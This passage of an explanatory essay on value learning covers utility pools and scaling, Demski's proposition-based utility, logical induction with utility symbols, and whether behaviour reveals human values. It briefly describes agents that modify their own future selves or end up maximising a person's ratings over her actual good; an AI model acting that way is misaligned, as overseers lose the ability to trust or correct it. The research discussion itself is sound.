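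A broad pool also gives the agent more to ask about. Soares imagines a system that has learned to value things that look like happy humans. It asks its programmers about wind patterns in the first week and elevation in the second, and asks whether the humans need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. A value learner would ask first about whatever seemed most likely to improve its decisions. It would start with the wind only if its prior gave theories on which wind matters about as much weight as theories on which minds matter.

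The designers must also provide the rule for what counts as evidence, P(U | h). Everitt and Hutter separate this rule from the agent's forecasts, using one probability distribution, B, for what will happen and another, C, for which utility function is right. Experience can correct the forecasts more easily than the rule. A drone that hits a tree on a route it expected to be clear can improve its forecasts, but it never observes utility directly, so it has no similar way to discover that its rule of evidence is wrong. If the designers programmed it to treat "I'm at home" as proof that the owner is at work, it would fly to the wrong place. A sound rule therefore needs a good observation model.

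### A common scale

Averaging utility functions also requires a common scale, although each function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Moving the zero does not change the order of the scores. For example, adding 5 to every value of the drone's home function adds 1.5 to all three. Changing the unit can change the order, so the next table shows the scores when we multiply every value of the home function, including the utility lost by asking, by a constant.

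| | Home function × 0.1 | Home function × 1 | Home function × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to work | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Deliver home | 0.3 | 3 | 90 |
| Ask first | 6.57 | 9 | 87.3 |
| Decision | Deliver to work | Ask | Deliver home |

The probabilities are the same in every column, and so are the preferences that each function represents. Yet the drone makes three different decisions.

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, show that a function's probability and its scale affect the agent's decisions only through their product. If s(U) is the gap between the best and worst values of U, they define the loudness of U as

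L(U) = P(U) × s(U) / Σ P(U′) × s(U′)

where the sum runs over every function U′ in the pool. Once we resize all the functions to have the same gap, the agent behaves exactly as if their loudnesses were their probabilities. In the last column of the table, the loudness of the home function is 0.3 × 30 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 30) ≈ 0.93. The drone believes that its owner is probably at work, but acts like one that is 93% sure she is at home. Designers who choose the probabilities carefully and the scales carelessly have therefore not settled how the agent will behave.

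Enough evidence would remove the problem, because the scale of a utility function no longer matters once the agent is certain of that function. But the scale affects whether the agent gathers that evidence. For example, the drone does not ask in the first and last columns.

The drone's designers could easily choose a scale, since the same person would presumably enjoy the same sandwich about as much in either place. A common scale for rival views of what matters is much harder to find. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a chicken's life matters as much as a person's and that it matters a thousandth as much. If a person's life counts as 1 on both views, a chicken's life is worth about 0.5 on average, and the agent saves three chickens rather than one person. If a chicken's life counts as 1 on both views, a person's life is worth about 500 on average, and the agent saves the person.

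Fallenstein and Stiennon cite the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that in many cases our intuitions support comparing how strongly different moral views favour something. They doubt that this helps an agent trying to learn someone else's utility function. If the agent's only evidence is that person's preferences, there is no fact about whether her preferences would be twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another.

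A fixed rule could set the scales instead. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports an attempt to find a principled rule, in which MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord took part. One candidate, min-max, scales every function to have the same gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes the agent could bring about. Others equalise the gap between the average and the best, or the variance. No candidate was best in every way, but min-max did best on formal tests. For instance, listing the same option twice does not change the scales it sets.

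All these rules share a flaw: adding an option the agent would never choose can change its choice among the others. Min-max gives the drone's two functions equal scales because each ranges from −1, for asking and then going to the wrong place, to 10. Now suppose the drone could also crash through its owner's kitchen window, which is worth −100 if she is at home and −1 if she is at work. The home function's range grows from 11 to 110, so min-max shrinks that function to a tenth of its previous scale relative to the other. This produces the first column of the table, and the drone flies to work without asking.

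A commenter on the post suggested giving one dollar the same value on every view, so that remote possibilities would not determine the scale. This has the same problem as the case of the person and the chicken, since choosing a different unit could change the answer. The commenter also accepted that the rule could go badly wrong for views on which money doesn't matter. Another of the commenter's suggestions was to divide some resources between the views now and postpone most of the bargaining until people understand better how to do it. This seems more sensible where decisions can wait, although the agent would still need a rule for dividing those resources now.

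### Approximating the ideal

Real agents cannot examine every possible history, and *Value learners & wireheading* argues that value learners work badly with shortcuts such as a limited planning horizon. An agent that looks only N steps ahead would want its next self to look only N − 1 steps ahead, so that both care about the same stretch of time, and it may modify itself to ensure this. At the following step it would want to shorten its horizon again. In the comments, the post's author compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just afterwards. In two years he will again be looking three years ahead, and worrying about the debt would spoil his fun, so his best plan now includes somehow stopping his later self from worrying.

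Any agent with a short, moving horizon can sabotage itself in this way, even if it has only one utility function. The problem is still serious for the proposal, because the case for a value learner rests on how the ideal version behaves. The post's author thinks it should be possible to avoid the problem, but had not found an approximation that kept the ideal agent's good properties.

Armstrong points out that even with a large pool, an agent need not define or store each utility function separately if it can somehow calculate or estimate their weighted sum. To choose between its three actions, the drone needs only the weighted sums 7, 3 and 9.

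## Can utility be a symbol in the agent's language, with evidence attached to it?

An agent might estimate the expected utility of each action directly, instead of averaging over Dewey's pool of utility functions. Its formal language would contain a name, called a utility symbol, for the utility of each action. The agent would estimate the symbol's value from evidence without being given a definition. The usual picture of expected utility seems to rule this out, because in that picture utility is calculated from a complete description of the outcome.

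### Utility as a function of complete worlds

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) calls this view reductive utility and divides it into three assumptions: an agent's beliefs are about which physical configuration the universe has, its preferences assign each configuration a number, and a computer program could calculate that number from a description of the configuration.

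If the description lists only particles but people care about beauty or consciousness, the utility function has to include a way to detect beauty or consciousness among the particles. This view also rules out uncertainty about value itself, since someone who knew all the physical facts could be unsure how good the world was only because she had not finished the calculation.

Demski concentrates on the third assumption. In his sense, a function is computable if there is a program that takes a margin of error and an endless string of ones and zeros describing the world, and prints the utility to within that margin. The program has to stop, so it can read only a finite part of the string. The rest of the string therefore can't change the utility by more than the margin allows.

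Some simple preferences fail this test. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button, and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as a string with a 1 on the day of the first press, such as 0000001…, or as endless zeros if there is no press. Suppose a program could compute the utility to within 1. Given the endless zeros, it would have to print a number close to −10 after reading, say, the first million days. If the first press came the next day, the program would read the same million zeros and print the same number, although the right answer would be 10.

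Nothing seems wrong with wanting somebody to press a button eventually, and Demski concludes that anyone who accepts such preferences as legitimate has a reason to give up reductive utility. A defender of reductive utility can welcome the ban on these preferences, because it also removes some well-known paradoxes about endless delay.

### Utility as a property of propositions

The alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their theory assigns both probability and utility to propositions, such as "it will rain" or "the agent presses the button tomorrow". We can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not" without assuming that any proposition describes a complete world. Their axioms imply that every proposition leaves out something that a more specific one could add.

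The utilities of different propositions must fit together. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The utility of "A or B" is the average of the utilities of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, this rule follows from the utilities of the worlds in which A or B is true. Here it is a condition on the agent's evaluations, which need not be based on worlds.

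The rule is enough to handle the button. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.25 to pressing it on the first day, 0.25 to pressing it on some later day and 0.5 to never pressing it. The utility of not pressing it on the first day is then

(0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10)) / (0.25 + 0.5) ≈ −3.3

If each day's probability of the first press is half that of the day before, the figure falls to about −7.8 after three days without a press. The agent can redo this calculation every morning without examining an endless history. In this simple case it would press the button at once, since pressing is worth 10. Demski offers this only as an example of coherent updating where the function on worlds is uncomputable, not as a solution to the paradoxes of delay.

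This view also suits the evidence people can provide. They have opinions about propositions, such as "it was right to wake me", rather than about configurations of the universe. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

### Kosoy's objections

In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, found the argument weak. She agrees that it is a mistake to define preferences over physical configurations, because the agent would have to redefine them whenever its understanding of physics improved. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their utilities, and would include a proof that the resulting agent behaves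 well. She also denies that utility functions must be abandoned. She points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps them but replaces ordinary expectations with a kind that allows for sets of probability distributions, though she concedes that this theory has its own problems.

Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones properly before generalising. She also gives a case in which the daily sum breaks down. Coin flips choose a random computer program at the beginning of time, and the agent presses the button on day n if that program halts after n steps. Such histories are easy to simulate, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to any desired precision. The utility of the agent's situation is 20 times this number, minus 10, so no program can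 compute that either.

In the same discussion, Demski explains that he included computability in the view he was attacking to make three points: beliefs can be about propositions instead of worlds, utilities can too, and once they are, an uncomputable function on worlds looks less strange. He says the contrast he drew was a false dichotomy, meant as illustration, and credits the main ideas to Jeffrey. This partly answers Kosoy, because the first two points hold even if nobody needs uncomputable functions. It does not deal with her example, though, since a program can approach Chaitin's constant from below by running more and more programs for longer, but can never tell how close it has come. An agent in that position can update its expectations every day, as Demski proposes, but only if they can be estimates with no known margin of error.

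Lopez-Wild's recent paper, *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, examines when we can describe an agent as maximising a computable utility function. The original theorem guarantees only that some utility function exists, and this function may be hard or impossible to calculate when there are infinitely many outcomes, as when economists treat income as continuous. Lopez-Wild counts a utility function as computable if an algorithm can take a coded description of a gamble or event and return its utility. This requirement is weaker than having to compute utility from a complete world, and Demski's agent would also have to meet something like it.

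Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, so that it can maximise any continuous utility function of its history. Continuity means that events far enough in the future make as little difference as we like. They prove that a best policy then always exists, and show that without continuity there may be none. Suppose an agent can claim a prize once, worth 1 − 1/t if claimed on day t. Waiting from day 10 to day 100 raises the prize from 0.9 to 0.99, and waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. This supports Kosoy's caution about wider classes of utility, though Demski's button is also discontinuous and still has an obvious best policy.

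Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to handle hypotheses that stop making predictions. Suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.8 to a future with utility 0.9 and leaves the other 0.2 unassigned. If the missing 0.2 is the chance that the agent dies, designers must supply a utility for death. With a utility of 0.5, the expected utility is 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82. If the missing 0.2 is ignorance, one option is to assume the worst possible future. If that future has utility 0, the expected utility is 0.72. The pessimistic calculation is easier to approximate by computer, but Wyeth and Hutter do not think that ignorance alone justifies pessimism.

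None of this supplies the language and update rule that Kosoy asked for. Demski's candidate is logical induction. Utility would then be a logically uncertain variable, meaning a number that the agent can reason about and estimate without having a function that computes it.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to sentences in a formal language. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the weather well but uncertainty about mathematics badly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a digit of pi. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Probability theory requires us to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian would be as sure of the digit as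 of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating it. An agent with axioms about utility faces the same difficulty, because it cannot immediately see everything that follows from them.

The method replaces this impossible standard with a market. For each sentence there is a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the sentence's probability. Three things happen each day:

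- A theorem prover, called the deductive process, adds to its list of proved sentences.
- Traders, which are computer programs, place orders to buy and sell shares at that day's prices. Each trader's computing time may grow only as a polynomial in the number of days, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
- The reasoner behind the market sets the prices and has to trade at them.

We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is logically consistent with what the theorem prover has listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

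*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper in which this theory first appeared, gives an example of exploitation. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From that day on, it gains 50 cents a day forever. The market has to raise the price to avoid being exploited.

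The main theorem in *Logical Induction* is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and the proof constructs one. Each trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so there are always prices at which a given trader has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines the traders into a single large one, includes more of them each day, and sets prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain. This proves that such reasoning is possible, but nobody could run the algorithm on a realistic problem.

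### A symbol for each action

No one appears to have fully described how a logical inductor could choose actions using utility symbols, but the main parts have been published. Demski treats utility as a logically uncertain variable. *Logical Induction* provides the market, a way to add new constants to the language, and a formula for expectations. The rest of the procedure below, including its numbers, is an illustration.

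1. For each available action a, add a constant u_a to the language, with the axiom that u_a is greater than 0 and at most 1. Nothing else defines it.
2. Add sentences about human judgements, and axioms that connect the judgements with the constants.
3. Run a logical inductor over this theory, and give it each new human judgement as it arrives.
4. For each action, work out the expected value of u_a from the prices of the sentences "u_a > i/k", where k is a whole number that sets the precision.
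5. Take the action with the highest expectation.

The formula for step 4 is

E(u_a) = [P(u_a > 0) + P(u_a > 1/k) + … + P(u_a > (k − 1)/k)] / k

The formula in step 4 averages k prices, each between 0 and 1, so its result always lies between 0 and 1. A more obvious formula would divide the scale into k intervals, multiply each interval's value by its probability, and add the results. But a logical inductor may take some time to learn that a number cannot lie in two intervals at once, and until it does, this formula could give an expectation above 1.

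In *Logical Induction*, a formula counts as a logically uncertain variable if the axioms prove that exactly one number satisfies it. The formula "the number equal to u_a" meets this condition trivially, although the axioms may never prove which number that is.

Suppose a household robot answers a night-time call from its owner's sister and has to decide whether to wake the owner or take a message. With k = 4, the prices might be as follows. In the last two columns, J is the sentence "she said before going to bed that she would rather be woken".

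| | Take a message | Wake her | Take a message, given J | Wake her, given J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(u > 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P(u > 1/4) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| P(u > 1/2) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| P(u > 3/4) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Expectation | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.775 |

Before it has any evidence about J, the robot takes a message, because 0.675 is more than 0.65. If it learns that J is true, it wakes her. The last two columns come from the rule for conditional probability, P(A | J) = P(A and J) / P(J). For example, if J has a price of 0.5 and "J, and the utility of waking her is above 3/4" has a price of 0.25, the conditional price is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

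The choice of k can change the robot's decision. The formula in effect rounds every utility up to the next quarter, so it can overstate an expectation by as much as 0.25, ten times the gap between the robot's first two figures. Suppose the prices for thresholds of 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for the message, and 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 for waking her. With k = 8, the expectations become 0.5625 for the message and 0.6 for waking her, so the robot wakes her even without learning J. *Logical Induction* avoids a permanent error of this kind by raising k by one each day.

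The axioms in step 2 are the observation model in another form. The simplest would be "if she says she would rather be woken, waking her has the higher utility", which treats her as infallible. A more cautious axiom might be "of her first thousand statements of this kind, at most a hundred are mistaken". In Dewey's value learner, the designers specify the probability of each utility function given every possible history. Here they can write down whatever general facts they trust, and the market finds prices that fit them.

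The theory does not quite cover evidence that comes from a human's answers. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after we condition it on an extra sentence, or on an infinite list of sentences that a program can produce efficiently, but a woman's answers to her robot do not come from a known program. *Logical Induction* notes that a market could be given a source of random bits, one each day, but leaves out the details. The robot can legitimately condition on the answers it has heard so far, because there are finitely many of them. The long-run theorems then apply to a robot that hears nothing more, or whose later evidence follows a computable pattern.

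### What the theorems guarantee

Some of the guarantees concern the limits of the prices. The price of every sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top for ever. The limits form a coherent set of probabilities, so "u_a > 3/4" cannot be more probable in the limit than "u_a > 1/2". The expectations also converge, and in the limit they respect linear relations between utilities. For example, if the axioms imply that tossing a coin between two actions has a utility halfway between theirs, then its limiting expectation is also halfway between theirs.

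A logical inductor also learns to predict what the theorem prover will eventually prove. This is more impressive than the results above, which a reasoner could achieve by waiting for proofs. Suppose a list of sentences is easy to write down and every sentence on it is provable, though the proofs may be enormously long. Provability induction, one of the central theorems in *Logical Induction*, guarantees that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After enough of them had turned out to be true, Hardy would have had reason to trust the next one before finding a proof.

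This would be most useful if human utility had an exact definition that was too hard to compute, such as Christiano's definition in terms of a simulated person's long reflection. Suppose the definition implies that telling the truth is better than lying in each of an endless series of cases, and that the only way to prove this for a given case is to run the simulation. Once the theorem prover has confirmed enough early cases, the market will assign a high probability to later ones long before anyone could run the simulation for them. If the verdicts instead favoured truth-telling in 70% of cases, with no pattern that an efficient trader could detect, the probability for each new case would approach 0.7.

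However, the guarantees do not cover any particular day. *Logical Induction* gives no bound on how long the market takes to learn a pattern. It also proves that a market remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and all the theorems would still hold. A robot making its most important decision that day would calculate an expected utility of zero for every action.

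### When the evidence never settles the symbol

The results about learning mostly concern sentences that the theorem prover eventually proves or refutes, and sentences about human utility may not be among them. Suppose that everything the robot will ever learn is consistent with both "u_wake > 1/2" and its negation, where u_wake is the symbol for waking her. Suppose the price stays at 40 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the sentence is false, the trader has lost $40 after a hundred days and keeps losing more. The theorem prover never rules this out, so the trader does not count as exploiting the market. A trader who sold a share every day would have the same problem if the sentence were true. Nothing forces the price up or down, unlike the price of "1 + 1 = 2".

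Traders can still profit from inconsistent prices. *Logical Induction* gives an example with two sentences that can't be proved individually, although "one or the other is true" can be. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the theorem prover lists "one or the other is true", the shares are worth at least $10, whichever sentence is true. So the market's prices have to be consistent with proved relations between the utilities of different actions, even if they never reveal the utilities themselves.

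The price of an undecided sentence cannot approach 0 or 1. If it fell towards 0, a trader with a dollar could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on, accumulating ever more shares that might each be worth a dollar. *Logical Induction* derives a lower bound on the limiting price from the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. Within such bounds, the limiting price depends on which logical inductor the designers build.

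A thought experiment shows this dependence. Suppose that the axioms and evidence are the same for waking the owner as for taking a message, and that one logical inductor settles on expectations of 0.7 for waking the owner and 0.6 for taking a message. Exchanging the two names everywhere in its calculations gives a new market with the expectations reversed. A trader that could exploit the new market could have exploited the old one with the names exchanged back, so the new market is a logical inductor too. A robot using the first inductor wakes its owner, while a robot using the second takes a message, although the robots have the same evidence and both inductors fully meet the criterion.

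The problem would remain even if the owner correctly answered every question of the form "is this better than that?" The robot would then have only a ranking, which would not settle its choice under uncertainty, just as the walker's ranking did not settle whether to take the umbrella. Questions about gambles could help if the axioms connected her answers to the scale.

The robot may meanwhile become very good at predicting what its owner will say. Garrabrant and colleagues consider an infinite series of yes-or-no symbols that the axioms do not mention. They show that a logical inductor's limiting prices predict such a series as well as any computable method could, up to a constant factor. If each symbol records one of her judgements, the robot can learn to forecast her judgements from experience. Observation eventually settles what she judges, but the utility of waking her is connected to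 her judgements only through the designers' axioms.

The designers could add an axiom that the utility of an action is whatever number the owner would give it the next morning. The evidence would then determine the symbol's value, but the robot would be maximising her ratings. If they allow for her ratings to be mistaken, the symbol may be closer to what they meant, but the evidence may never determine its value. People could also add traders to the market to influence the price, but this would not make the evidence more conclusive.

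Demski acknowledges a related problem with the button. If delay brings some benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing it for ever. Each day it might be fairly confident that it would press the button eventually, and no finite wait would refute this. A theorem in *Logical Induction* about programs that never halt shows that the agent would learn not to expect a press within a thousand years, or within any other period it could calculate in advance. But unless its axioms proved that it would never press the button, the probability of a press at some time would not fall to zero. Demski points out that these beliefs are coherent, but he counts the behaviour as a problem for alignment because designers might strongly object to it.

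### Actions the agent will not take

A design closer to Jeffrey's theory would use a single symbol, U, for how well things go, and judge each action by the expected value of U given that the agent takes that action. The agent could then learn about U from what actually happens, but it would have to condition on sentences that it may be almost certain are false.

*Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own prices. The robot chooses its action from those prices by a fixed rule, so it could learn to predict its own choices. Suppose it prices "I wake her" at 0.001 and "I wake her, and U is above 1/2" at 0.0009. The conditional probability that waking her turns out well is then 0.9. If the second price were only 0.0008 lower, at 0.0001, the conditional probability would be 0.1, and waking her would look like a bad action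 instead of a good one.

The market provides no incentive to correct such an error. If the robot never wakes its owner, both sentences about waking her are false, so prices near zero are right for both. The robot could therefore take messages for ever because of a poor estimate that its own behaviour prevents anyone from testing.

When the condition has a price of exactly zero, calculating the conditional probability would mean dividing by zero. *Logical Induction* sets the probability to 1 in that case, which simplifies the theorems. Readers can ignore this convention, but it would matter to designers. Every sentence "U > i/k" would have a conditional price of 1, so the robot would give the highest possible rating to any action it was completely certain not to take.

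Designers could make the robot try each action occasionally, so that no price gets too close to zero. That may be acceptable for telephone calls, but not for actions that could do permanent harm.

Using a separate symbol for each action avoids the division, because "u_wake > 1/2" has a price whether or not the robot wakes her. But if she sleeps through the night, nothing later shows directly how good it would have been to wake her. The robot has to rely on what she says about how being woken that night would have been, how she reacted on other nights, and the axioms that connect this evidence to the symbol.

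## How much does human behaviour reveal about human utility?

Almost all evidence about human utility comes from what people do, such as choosing, rating, complaining or answering a question. An agent can learn from this behaviour only through an observation model, which describes how behaviour depends on utility. A single mistake would refute a model in which people always choose what is best for them, so researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often.

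### The standard observation model

In the standard model, a person with the options a, b and so on chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [exp(β × U(a)) + exp(β × U(b)) + …]

Here exp is the exponential function and β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes the best option. AI researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. With two options this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use to turn people's comparisons of a language model's answers into scores:

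P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(a) − U(b)]))

Suppose the household robot's owner finishes an episode of a series at midnight. The robot thinks it equally likely that another episode is better for her than bed by 2 units of utility and that bed is better by 1. She starts another episode. With β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.88 on the first hypothesis and 0.27 on the second, so the new probability that another episode is better is

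(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

The same choice would raise the probability to 0.95 if β were 3 and leave it at 0.5 if β were 0. If β were −1, which describes someone who tends to choose what is worse for her, the probability would fall to 0.14.

Under the formula, the frequency of a choice reveals the size of the gap, which a ranking does not, but only multiplied by β. If she watches on 88% of nights, β times the gap is about 2, so the gap could be 2 with β = 1, or 20 with β = 0.1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that behaviour cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the level of noise. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reports that, without further assumptions, choices between pairs cannot show how hard each comparison was. Someone who picks one pension over another 60% of the time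 may be nearly indifferent, or may care a great deal and find the documents confusing.

Even the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between actions depend partly on the formula the observer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that a person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time, her choices reveal only which action is best. If the observer assumes that she is becoming Boltzmann-rational with a known β, her choices also reveal how good each action is, once the observer fixes the zero of the scale.

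Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces their explanation to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. It assumes that the person always chooses what is best for her, but knows things the observer does not, such as that she has a headache tonight. The two explanations can fit the same data but differ on what would help her. Under the economists' explanation, the owner is right to go to bed on the 12% of nights when she does so, but if she is Boltzmann-rational, she is making a mistake that a robot could correct.

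The model can still be very useful. Google Maps used it to learn people's preferences among routes from 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Drivers know their own journeys well, and their errors may be close to random, but people's errors in other choices are often systematic. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A machine that applied the formula to their bids would infer that the value of a box of chocolates depends on those digits.

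### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an agent cannot learn both people's biases and their values from behaviour alone.

Suppose the agent already knows a person's policy perfectly, meaning it knows what she does in every possible situation. It has to split this policy into a reward function R and a planner p. Here R represents what she values, not a signal she receives. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her intelligence, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is her actual policy.

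Their first theorem is that every reward function fits the owner's behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces her actual policy whatever the reward function is. The table shows four pairs of planner and reward function that fit an owner who always watches another episode.

| Planner | Reward for watching | Reward for bed | What a robot maximising the reward would do |
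|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Start the episode |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Dim the lights |
| Watches whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Adds 2 to whatever is pleasant now, then picks the highest | 0 | 1 | Dim the lights |

The last pair is roughly how the owner might describe herself in the morning. The second pair matches it only because she is making a mistake tonight. When she pulls her hand off a hot stove, the second pair implies she would be better off leaving it there.

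Observing the owner in more situations would not help, because her policy already covers them all. The possible loss is also large. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function. Every reward function fits the owner's behaviour, so observing her cannot rule that one out.

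### Why the simplest split is not the intended one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they generally prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A short program can recover the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
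2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, the second adds minus signs, and the third stores the policy in the planner.
3. These three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. The intended pair contains extra information, such as how strongly the present moment pulls on her and when, so it is longer.

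Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to write down, each of the first three pairs takes 1,020, and the intended pair takes 1,100. A prior like AIXI's, which halves the probability for each extra bit, then makes each of the first three pairs about 10^24 times as probable as the intended pair. All four pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation can change these ratios.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the third step for any programming language in which the conversions are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgements of rationality depend on much besides the behaviour itself. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice in an experiment was rational after hearing an argument. They also object to the idea that biases are simple, perhaps because they were the best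 use of limited brainpower in the conditions in which people evolved. They argue that this seems extremely hard to work out in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

Their argument does not depend entirely on the conjecture. If we negate every reward in the intended pair and have the planner reverse the signs again before it chooses, the new pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, but it implies that the owner is better off staying up. If a value learner gave both pairs equal probability, their utilities would cancel and every action would have an expected utility of zero. Any remaining preference would come from the difference of a few bits in the lengths of the two programs.

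Other measures of simplicity do little better. Counting running time would penalise the first pair if its planner had to check each action against the policy in turn, but an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a planner that recognises this kind of reward function and runs the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex does not help either, since one could use the first pair in some situations and the third in the rest.

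### What designers could add to behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it could not deduce from observation. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A designer might write one by hand, such as "what a person endorses in the morning counts for more than what she does at midnight".

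Economists often assume that they know a person's reward for one action in every situation, for instance that staying at home is always worth zero. If they also know her beliefs and how much she discounts the future, they can calculate all the other rewards from her choices. Rawat and Rust warn that assuming this one reward is far from harmless. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what she would do in new circumstances.

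We could also look inside the person. In Mindermann and Armstrong's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Her call is consistent with wanting the money and thinking she will win, but also with wanting to flatter Bob and thinking she will lose. It would help to know that she runs a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, and a brain has no named variables.

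The theorem concerns an agent that has only behaviour to go on, so labelled examples offer a way round it. Designers could first train a program to predict people without dividing them into a planner and a reward, then show it thousands of cases in which somebody has labelled the motive, for example that she got up because she was thirsty, or stayed on the sofa because the remote was out of reach. The more labels the program has, the less the result depends on how the program measures the simplicity of explanations. This reply applies the argument from cats to motives. It does not assume that people maximise anything, and it seems to be the best of the replies. But the labels are themselves normative assumptions, supplied case by case, and the labellers may share mistakes about motives just as they may about outcomes.

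*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more technical version, in which a program learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks whose rewards the designers know or can label. For example, the designers might pay people to win a game and see how they fall short. To apply the result to the rest of life, the designers would have to assume that people make much the same kinds of mistakes about sleep or marriage as they do in the game.

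Designers could also rely on what people say about their values. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested that the AI first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, and then learn their utility only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this assumes people can be mistaken in anything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go. He thought it better than most such assumptions but still possibly wrong. For instance, people may say they want to be free from manipulation when they would be better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. The commenter accepted this, and Shah allowed that the inferred utility might still be close enough to give people a great future. Even the order of the questions, however, can change what people say about their values.

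### Inferring values from other values

Even an agent with a good observation model would see people choose among only a tiny fraction of the things they care about. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could learn from his behaviour that he does not want one. His paper *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. People solve it easily. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health, which he presumably values.

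De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should reason in the same way. If r(o) is the value someone places on an outcome o for its own sake, its total value to her is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value connected with x if o happens, minus the expected value if o does not happen, using her own beliefs about the probabilities.

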